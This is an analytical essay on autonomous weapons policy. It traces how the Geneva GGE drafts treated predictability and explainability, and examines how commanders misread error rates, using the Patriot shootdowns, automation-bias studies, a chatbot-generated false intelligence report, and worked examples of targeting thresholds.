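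The directive is more concrete about operators. Trained operators must readily understand the controls, including which actions they perform and which the system performs. They must also receive feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care. A commander who never asks what her munition could misidentify as a tank has arguably not taken appropriate care, but she would have to infer that herself.

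The department can also rewrite its directive without asking Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would put design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into statute. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

Britain has relied more on procedures it already had. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* said AI in weapons was not a new kind of challenge for the armed forces, which have long experience of adapting to new technology. The Ministry of Defence was still assessing how its existing legal, safety and regulatory arrangements might need to change. Since 2022 the ministry has also had a principle that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must give them the means to do so. This closely resembles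 the American wording, and it is just as unclear whether an officer ordering a launch is a "relevant" individual and whether an "appropriate" understanding includes the error rate for tractors.

### Four words in the Geneva drafts

A policy binds only the armed forces that adopt it. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons was asked to agree on elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks.

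Much of the argument was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that the chair asked delegates whether the phrase meant people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If they can, what the commander knows at launch matters a great deal, because she may have no later chance to use her judgement.

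An early version of the text addressed this knowledge fairly directly. States were to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". For the loitering munition, "predictable" would mean that the commander can foresee that it will dive on some tractors, "reliable" that it performs consistently, and "traceable" that somebody can follow an attack back to the setting or decision that caused it. "Explainable" is the most demanding of the four. The explanation had to reach the people responsible for using the weapon, which the American directive does not require.

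The version of 18 December 2025 no longer contained the clause. In that draft, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states should ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. States could do this partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. A commander could therefore make up for some of what she does not know by limiting the weapon to a smaller search area.

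Under the December draft, states should also make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. They should do this through realistic testing and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. They should provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

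An army that followed all this conscientiously would probably produce something like the long briefing. But these passages use "should", and none mentions error rates or thresholds. The draft's prohibitions are firmer. One forbids using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. That would stop a commander from launching a munition whose behaviour nobody can foresee, but it would help less when the commander could have learned about the tractors and was never told.

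In den Bosch presented the changes to observers, including civil-society groups, at an online meeting on 28 January 2026, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Human Rights Watch urged states to restore the deleted clause, arguing that human control over force is not meaningful without those four qualities.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed one passage that remained, on interfaces and training, because it would contribute to users' functional understanding, which the coalition considers a key part of meaningful human control. But it also argued that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon has the four qualities. This is a good point about training, which can teach a commander what a weapon usually does but cannot make an erratic weapon predictable.

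The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in the July draft that restored the requirement for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, this time in the "operation and functioning" of autonomous weapons. The old clause had applied these terms to a weapon's effects. If testers tell the commander that the munition attacks tractors because raised loaders look like gun barrels, they have explained an effect in terms she can use. Explaining how the software functions might require the technical knowledge that Wood and his critics disagree about.

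On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair circulated another revision. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he kept terms, presumably these four, that some delegations did not regard as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict, and added an explanation of what each required. He also told delegates that the new wording would ensure only that "it can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure.

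He was right that no government can guarantee what an officer understands, but the two wordings have different consequences. If a complete test report is locked in a safe at the procurement office, somebody can understand the munition even though the brigade commander does not. A compromise wording was possible, because a state can at least ensure that the commander receives the report's main findings.

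### The text of 5 September

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version that states adopted in the early hours of 5 September no longer contained the four words. In den Bosch described the remaining text to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records him as saying that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances.

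| Version | What it required of the weapon or its users | As described by |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for use | Human Rights Watch |
| 18 December 2025 | Four words deleted; people to understand capabilities, limitations and effects through testing and training | GGE on LAWS |
| July 2026 | Four words restored, for operation and functioning | ICRC |
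| 3 September 2026 | Disputed terms kept and explained; understanding need only be possible | In den Bosch |
| 5 September 2026 | Four words deleted again; understanding need only be possible | Human Rights Watch and In den Bosch |

The wording on human control also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the replacement because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch still counts it as an achievement that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement in complying with the law.

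Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version dropped references to design and development. A commander depends on records from those stages to learn the weapon's embedded values, so an instrument that covers only use would apply to her but not to the people who know most about the weapon.

Not every state that accepted the weakened text thought it created new duties. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. A commander does not need either, but independent testers might need them to find out why a munition attacks tractors.

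### Whether the duty should be binding

The ICRC argues that some of this is already law. In its August paper, it says that the requirement of predictability and the other three qualities, and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put into practice the old prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On this view, a commander who launches a munition without any idea what it will hit breaks the law with or without a new treaty. A treaty would clarify the duty and set out how states should equip her to meet it, including by testing weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

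The ICRC has proposed limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, a limit that earlier drafts contained. This would also reduce how much a commander has to find out. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander who sends a munition after such buses needs to know what each one is being used for at the moment of attack, which she probably cannot. She would not have this problem if she could send it only after tanks. She would still need the munition's error rates, because the restriction does not prevent it from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

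Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches". Binding rules could also help commanders get information about a weapon. Two allied brigades might launch the same munition, one with a full list of its known errors and the other with only a statement that it is approved. If the second brigade's commander asked for the list, a binding rule would give her more to rely on than her ally's policy would.

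Reuters reported in September that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of armed conflict is meant to limit.

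Flexible rules have some advantages. The crew of a warship's Phalanx gun needs to know which aircraft might resemble an incoming missile, while the brigade commander needs to know about farm machinery, and a single list of required facts would not suit either well. Strictly requiring weapons to be explainable might also rule out an opaque weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a transparent one, which would leave civilians worse off.

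Critics are also partly right that the four words have no agreed meaning. An engineer would probably call a system traceable if she could follow a result back to its cause, but the US Defense Department's ethical principles use "traceable" to require that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology. A treaty that used the word without defining it would encourage each state to adopt the least demanding meaning.

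But this is an argument for defining the words, as the chair tried to do on 3 September, not for deleting them. Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, but it doesn't say which state opposed which word. The United States could hardly object that explainability is meaningless when its own directive requires it. A US objection would make more sense if it were about who decides what explainability requires.

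Flexibility is also a weaker argument against a modest duty than against a strict one. States could agree that whoever fields an autonomous weapon must tell commanders its known errors, the test conditions and the setting to which the figures apply. The same rule could cover a naval gun and a loitering munition, although the information provided would differ. This disclosure would not reveal source code, but states might still resist it because an enemy who obtained the list would know which objects to make its tanks resemble.

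In November, states could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed doing so before the review conference, AP reported, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which drew on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. On 21 November the conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

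Anews reported from Geneva that under that mandate the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The group could restore the four words, but it would again need the agreement of the states that opposed them. If the talks run their full course, a commander who wants to know about the tractors will have to rely until 2028 on Article 57, on whatever information her army's policy provides, and on asking for the rest herself.

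## Whether people understand the error figures they are given

Even if the brigade commander asks for the missing figures and gets the long briefing, she may misread it, or understand it but launch without taking it into account. Researchers have studied both problems, but mostly in people taking a machine's advice about one case at a time.

Keating (2026) explains in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people with automation bias accept an automated system's results too readily and overlook signs of trouble that the system has not flagged. The opposite mistake is unwarranted rejection, which means refusing to use a machine that does better than the alternative. For example, a commander who hears that the munition once hit a tractor might ban it from her brigade and instead order artillery fire that kills more farmers than the munition would have.

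### Misreading a rate

Doctors have to interpret similar figures. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2007) describes how 160 gynaecologists were asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. About 1% of women like her have the disease. The test detects 90% of cancers, but it is also positive for 9% of healthy women. Only 21% of the doctors chose the right answer, about one in ten. Most chose eight or nine in ten.

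The answer is easier to see in whole numbers. Of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 89 also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 positive results are right.

A commander can make the same mistake with the hypothetical munition from the testing example. If she knows that it attacks 5% of civilian vehicles at its permissive setting, she might expect about one in 20 of its attacks to be wrong, but nearly a third of them were.

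### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for such a missile, so they fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence found in its accident summary that the crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence.

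The Patriot's computer had identified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the jet fit them as it came in to land. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. In effect, somebody had given the Patriot a permissive doubt threshold, and the army then used it where many friendly aircraft were flying. The lesson, according to the Australian Army website The Cove, is that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. Schraagen writes in *Bounded Autonomy* that the guns that defend warships against missiles have the same weakness and will also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria.

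The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had done little to help them doubt the symbol. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats rather than specifically Iraqi ones, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

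In a statement to the British Parliament, a minister stressed that there was no single cause (Hansard, 2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to its crew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). Vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating on its own. FlightGlobal also described the battery's operators as newly trained. If the Tornado had answered the battery's challenge, the operators would probably have held their fire whatever symbol they saw.

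Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misclassified a jet as a ballistic missile.

Doubts about the Patriot's reliability existed long before the war, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades had not solved the problem, and the findings had not reached the crews' training or procedures. The brigade commander would be in much the same position if nobody passed on the test results for tractors.

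The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also investigated. Its report *Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

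The board's figures also show how a low error rate can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft. That is one error in about 20,000 flights, so a short briefing could have described the Patriot as more than 99.99% accurate. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or nearly one in five, were friendly.

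The army taught the Patriot crews to trust the system and gave them little practice at noticing its mistakes. Their automation bias came from this training, although people usually treat such bias as a weakness of the operator. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Experiments on trust and displayed confidence

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either a person or an AI system and could change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

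A short introduction to AI might therefore make some officers overconfident. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not test a course. Their participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. But participants responded differently when the researchers described an adviser as highly competent, which is a reason to worry about a briefing that consists of "Approved, 99% accurate".

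A more detailed briefing may not be enough either, if its figures are only averages. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied 30 instructor pilots for *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator with software that helped to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the software's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, which was updated during the flight. The pilots who saw these updates had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to change their response when the first one did not work, and estimated the software's accuracy better.

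This is good evidence that showing professionals a system's confidence can help them in a dangerous task. However, a commander who launches the loitering munition is more like the pilots who had only the overall figure, because the munition has not yet detected a vehicle and there is no confidence score to show her.

Showing people a system's confidence does not always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict, with an AI system's help, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants saw the system's confidence, they relied on the system more when it was more likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the machine lacks to correct its mistakes. A commander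 often has such knowledge; she may know, for example, that the harvest has begun.

Telling commanders why a weapon fails may lead them to rely on it too much. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, tested the effect of such explanations in three studies. Students looked at slides of the countryside around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they thought the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a good aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made students rely on the aid more, even when trust in it was unwarranted.

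Telling the brigade commander that the munition confuses raised front loaders with gun barrels could help her predict that it will attack cranes. It could also reassure her that the experts understand the problem, and make her more willing to launch than the error rates justify, so she needs the rates along with the explanation.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft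 were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format military decision-makers usually treat as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

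CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A defence official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorously verifying intelligence.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has published what the analyst checked or how much time there was. It is a weaker explanation for the officers who prepared the boarding, because they apparently did not know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, and its format made a guess look like a well-supported finding, much as the label "approved" can hide a munition's poor results with tractors.

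Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that even before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to brief their colleagues on the uncertainty behind their data, or never asked where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origins. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several of CNN's sources thought that young analysts, who are used to these tools, were especially likely to trust them without enough questioning. This is only an impression, but it would fit Horowitz and Kahn's finding that a little knowledge can increase automation bias.

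Recent studies of chatbots support this. Defense One (2026) reports a study at Wharton, a business school, which found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a Princeton study which found that a popular chatbot's ordinary conversational style left users more confident but "no closer to the truth".

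People may also know a system's error rate and rely on the system anyway. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identifies suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. If the report is right, a better briefing would not have been enough. Someone would also have had to decide that a 10% error rate was too high, or give the personnel time to find the mistakes.

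But automation bias cannot explain every failure that involves AI. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military Times, citing CNN's sources, reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign held people responsible. Reading a recognition system's error rates carefully would not have corrected the outdated intelligence.

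People also reach false certainty without a machine. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concludes that machines should not make such decisions, though he accepts that AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions between his sources. Agreement between sources can also give a commander false confidence in a munition, because the manufacturer, the testers and the lawyers may all have relied on the same trials when they approved it.

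In KSL NewsRadio's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the public often underestimates how cautious the US military is about new technology. She explained that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrong identifications.

### What carries over to the decision to launch

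The analyst had one answer from the chatbot and could have compared it with the ship's manifest. The brigade commander has no particular identification to check, because she must judge every attack the munition might make before it has made any of them.

The difference affects how she should think about risk. At the middle setting, the munition attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters, but the overall risk of a false engagement can be higher than 1%. If it flies over 20 civilian vehicles before it finds a military one, the chance that it attacks one of the 20 is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20), assuming that its errors are independent. At the permissive setting, with a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance is about 64%. The experiments on advice did not test whether people can work out this overall risk from the rate per vehicle, because their participants judged one aircraft, slide or person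 at a time.

The commander also gets less feedback than Dzindolet's students, who lost trust in the aid because they saw it make mistakes. She may never find out what her munition hit, so if she trusts it too much at first, she may still trust it too much after many launches.

Updates on the weapon's confidence could help an operator, as they helped the pilots, if she has a working link and enough time to recall the munition. Before launch, the closest substitute the commander has is the separate error rates in the long briefing.

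The commander's task is in some ways easier than those in the experiments. She may have hours to decide, staff who can question the figures, and the option of choosing another weapon. A patrol leader with two minutes is closer to the position of the Patriot crew, who had one minute, and so is an officer who approves many targets in quick succession. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

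The difficulty of reading error rates is the finding that applies most directly to commanders. The gynaecologists misunderstood what a known error rate meant for a whole group of people, rather than trusting a machine too much in one case. A commander likewise has to work out what a known error rate means for all the vehicles on a road.

### Training and presentation that help

Gigerenzer and colleagues taught the gynaecologists to turn percentages into counts of people, as in the calculation with 1,000 women. Afterwards, 87% chose the right answer, up from 21%. *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, compared this method with teaching people to put probabilities into a formula. Those who learned to use counts did better immediately and retained more.

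Doctors and students are not brigade commanders, but the arithmetic is the same, and rewording a briefing takes almost no effort. A commander who is given "a false-positive rate of 30% for tractors" must still work out what share of attacks in the valley would hit one. Her staff could instead write that "about six attacks in ten would hit a tractor", though they would have to recalculate that figure whenever the traffic changed.

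The case for training people on a weapon's mistakes rests more on investigations than on experiments. The British board criticised training that neglected false alarms, and Hawley wanted crews to develop expertise in supervising the Patriot instead of only learning its routines. Simulations like those Devitt proposes could include the munition's known errors, so that a commander sees it dive on a simulated tractor before she has to decide whether to deploy it. Trainers would also have to show its successes and errors in realistic proportion. Otherwise, she might react like Dzindolet's students and reject a weapon that does less harm than the artillery.

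Software can also prompt people to check. Keating reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven, the targeting system it makes for the US military, to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The extra review might catch an outdated record, but it could also give officers another reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

A commander's staff can test her understanding by asking how many of the munition's next ten attacks in this valley would probably hit a tractor. According to the long briefing, the answer is about six. If she says three, she has probably confused the share of tractors that the munition attacks with the share of its attacks that hit tractors.

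## How a threshold is matched to a place, a time and a class of targets

The figure of six applies only to this valley during the harvest. In winter, when the tractors are in their barns, the munition might hit none at the same setting. A threshold that is too permissive for one deployment can be acceptable in another, so the commander has to judge it together with the place, the time and the class of targets.

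### The same weapon on different roads

In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull describes a hypothetical weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull writes that the risk seems unacceptable at first, because destroying one armoured vehicle is a modest gain compared with the deaths of a busload of children.

How often the weapon would hit a bus depends on the traffic. This table applies Trumbull's two rates to four roads. The arithmetic is not his, and it assumes that the army sends enough of these weapons to examine every vehicle once.

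| Vehicles on the road | Armoured vehicles hit | Buses hit | Share of strikes that hit buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 armoured, 10 buses | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 armoured, 100 buses | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 armoured, 200 buses | 99 | 20 | 17% |
| 100 armoured, 1,000 buses | 99 | 100 | 50% |

On a road with two buses for every armoured vehicle, the weapon makes 0.99 correct strikes and 0.2 wrong ones per armoured vehicle, so about 17% of its strikes (0.2 out of 1.19) hit buses. On a road with ten armoured vehicles for every bus, about 1% do, even though the software and the threshold are the same.

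The balancing formula gives a rough idea of which roads are acceptable. If destroying a full school bus does 99 times as much harm as destroying an armoured vehicle does good, at least 99% of strikes must be right, and only the road with ten armoured vehicles for every bus reaches that figure. If the buses are empty and a wrong strike does only four times as much harm as a right one does good, 80% is enough. Even the road with two buses for every armoured vehicle would then be acceptable, because 83% of the weapon's strikes there are right. These percentages are averages, and the weapon's most doubtful strikes would be right less often.

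### The class of targets

The commander also chooses the class of targets. Few civilian vehicles resemble a tank, but armies and farmers often drive the same lorries. If she sent a munition to attack military lorries, its software might identify a lorry with near certainty but have no means of determining whose it was. A stricter threshold would not help, because the doubt is about who is using the vehicle.

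Narrowing the class of targets can sometimes prevent the same mistaken attacks as a stricter threshold. Narrower criteria might have kept the Patriot from firing at the Tornado in 2003. Similarly, the commander could restrict a munition to tracked vehicles with turrets, if its software can distinguish them from other vehicles. That would probably spare the buses, but it would also spare the enemy's wheeled armoured cars, and an excavator might still be at risk.

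An autonomous weapon can be safe to use against a class of targets in one place and dangerous in another. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, expects armed forces to build autonomous weapons for targets that machines can identify fairly easily, such as submarines, radar stations and tanks. But he asks what assurance anyone can give that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat carrying refugees for an enemy vessel. This concern applies in the Mediterranean, where refugees cross by boat, but hardly at all under the Arctic ice.

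### Night flights and school zones

In Trumbull's example, the weapon's threshold stays the same, but the operator changes how she uses the weapon. She launches it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. She also finds out where the schools are and programs the weapon to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away from them, because school buses are generally parked there overnight.

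Flying the weapon at night mainly reduces the harm from each error. The weapon can still mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, but the bus is probably empty. Keeping the weapon away from schools reduces the number of errors, because it encounters fewer buses.

Suppose an area contains 200 buses. By day, each bus carries 30 children, and only 20 of the buses are parked at schools. At night, 180 are parked at schools, and one bus in ten has somebody asleep inside. These invented figures, combined with Trumbull's error rate of one bus in ten, would give the following results.

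| Deployment | Buses within reach | Buses hit | People in those buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no exclusion zones | 200 | 20 | 600 |
| Day, exclusion zones | 180 | 18 | 540 |
| Night, no exclusion zones | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Night, exclusion zones | 20 | 2 | Probably none |

The exclusion zones save 18 buses at night but only two by day, when most buses are out on their routes. An officer who kept the zones but moved the launch to the morning would lose nearly all of that protection.

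Trumbull says that flying at night eases concerns about collateral damage, and so about proportionality. But if the weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the bus is the object of the attack, so the rule at stake is distinction. Even an empty bus is a civilian object, so the commander still has to decide whether the doubt about it is tolerable, though more doubt is tolerable if nobody is likely to be inside. Trumbull also suggests using a smaller warhead in towns. That does concern proportionality, because it protects people near a real armoured vehicle, but it would do little for the passengers of a bus that the weapon dived into.

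Both measures also assume that the buses keep to a peacetime timetable. In a war, the authorities may close the schools and use the buses to evacuate people at night, or families who have lost their homes may sleep in them. The zones also depend on an accurate map of schools, and the intelligence behind the strike in Minab did not show the school there. Trumbull does not say whether the testers measured the one-in-ten rate by day or at night. If they measured it by day, the rate at night could be higher.

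### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

A commander can sometimes adjust the threshold to suit the deployment, rather than plan the deployment around it. This depends on how late the weapon accepts a change, and Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish three possibilities.

Engineers may fix the threshold during development, leaving the commander to choose only where, when and against what to use the weapon. If officials chose the setting for a desert battle and she is fighting in farmland, she may be able to find a place or time in which the farmland is empty enough. If she can't, the threshold is unsuitable and she should not deploy the weapon. She can't excuse a launch by saying she could not change the setting, because she could have chosen not to launch.

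Other weapons let somebody set the threshold before launch. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine one setting for an area where enemy forces have been very active and another for an area where they have not. An adjustable threshold makes the weapon more useful, but the commander needs error rates for the setting she picks. Raising the minimum score only removes attacks, so if the testers measured the loitering munition at 0.80 and 0.95, she knows that at 0.90 it will attack no more tractors than at 0.80 and no fewer than at 0.95. If 0.80 is the most permissive setting anyone has tested, she can say very little about 0.70, except that it will be no safer.

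A more advanced weapon might let its operator change the threshold during flight. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, the operator tightens it by radio after an intelligence report of displaced civilians in the area. She can do so only if the link holds and the report reaches her in time. Designers could reduce the danger to civilians by making the munition switch to its strictest setting whenever it loses the link, but an enemy could then partly protect its tanks by jamming.

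Schmitt and Thurnher also foresee weapons that adjust themselves according to rules programmed in advance, such as one that accepts more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly forces. That rule makes sense during an enemy attack, but refugees also drive towards the side they expect to protect them, and the weapon would accept more doubt about a bus full of them too. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS includes a safeguard against systems that modify their own mission parameters. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers this rule, since a person wrote the rule but nobody would decide to give that particular bus less protection.

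### Active and quiet battlefields

Schmitt and Thurnher would tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a relatively calm area. There are two possible reasons for this, which do not always apply together.

An attacker might accept a lower confidence score where the fighting is heavy for two reasons. The first is that there may be more military vehicles and fewer civilian ones there. If so, the same score is more likely to be right, as on a road with ten armoured vehicles for every bus, and the attacker isn't really tolerating more doubt about each vehicle. The second is that holding fire can do more harm. An armoured vehicle left alone in a quiet area may do nothing all day, while one left alone during an assault may kill a platoon. In this case the attacker accepts a greater risk of error in return for a larger benefit.

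Heavy fighting proves that the enemy is present, but not that civilians have left. They may be trapped by the fighting, or be too old or ill to move. Fighting can be as heavy in a besieged town as in an empty desert. Trapped civilians may also look military because they drive fast without lights, leave the road to avoid shelling, or travel in a convoy for safety. Software trained on ordinary traffic may then make more mistakes than it did in tests.

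Leveringhaus reaches a similar conclusion by considering where wars now happen. He accepts that deploying an autonomous weapon in an extremely remote environment might not be reckless. But he thinks it usually would be in the kinds of places where states have fought over the past 25 years, because the weapon is inherently unpredictable. He also suggests that trust in precise weapons has encouraged armies to use them where accidents are bound to happen, such as over densely populated cities. A commander who believes her munition has a well-chosen threshold could make the same mistake.

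Leveringhaus is too sweeping about weapons whose error rates testers have measured in similar conditions, since a known error rate is a kind of predictability. But his distinction between remote and populated places is more useful than the one between active and quiet battlefields. Before accepting a permissive threshold, the commander should ask how many civilians are still in the area and what would be lost by holding fire. If 200 buses are evacuating a town under bombardment, heavy fighting is a reason to expect buses on the road, so the munition needs a stricter threshold there than in a quiet town where the buses are parked and empty.

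### How long a setting stays suitable

Conditions can also change between launch and attack. With human-controlled weapons, people can sometimes reconsider up to the moment of impact. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may be in the air for a long time. For an autonomous weapon, they are concerned about the delay after the last point at which a person could set its values.

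The information behind those values can be older still, as in their example of an outdated pattern-of-life analysis. Suppose analysts watch a town for two weeks in August and find that buses run only from seven to nine in the morning and from three to five in the afternoon. The staff program a strict threshold for those hours and a permissive one for the rest of the day. In September, power cuts force the school to teach in the evening. A munition launched that month attacks a bus at seven in the evening, ten minutes into its flight. The information behind the setting was a month old, though the commander may feel that her decision was recent. She needs to ask when the analysts stopped watching as well as how long the munition will fly.

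The longer the flight, the more likely the threshold is to become unsuitable before it ends. Suppose each hour brings a 2% chance of an event that makes the threshold unsuitable, such as the start of an evacuation. The chance of such an event is about 4% during a two-hour flight and about 38% (1 − 0.98^24) during a 24-hour flight, like that of the weapon Trumbull imagines loitering over 100 square miles. A 24-hour flight also rules out his other remedy, because a weapon launched at ten in the evening to avoid the school run will still be searching when the school run begins.

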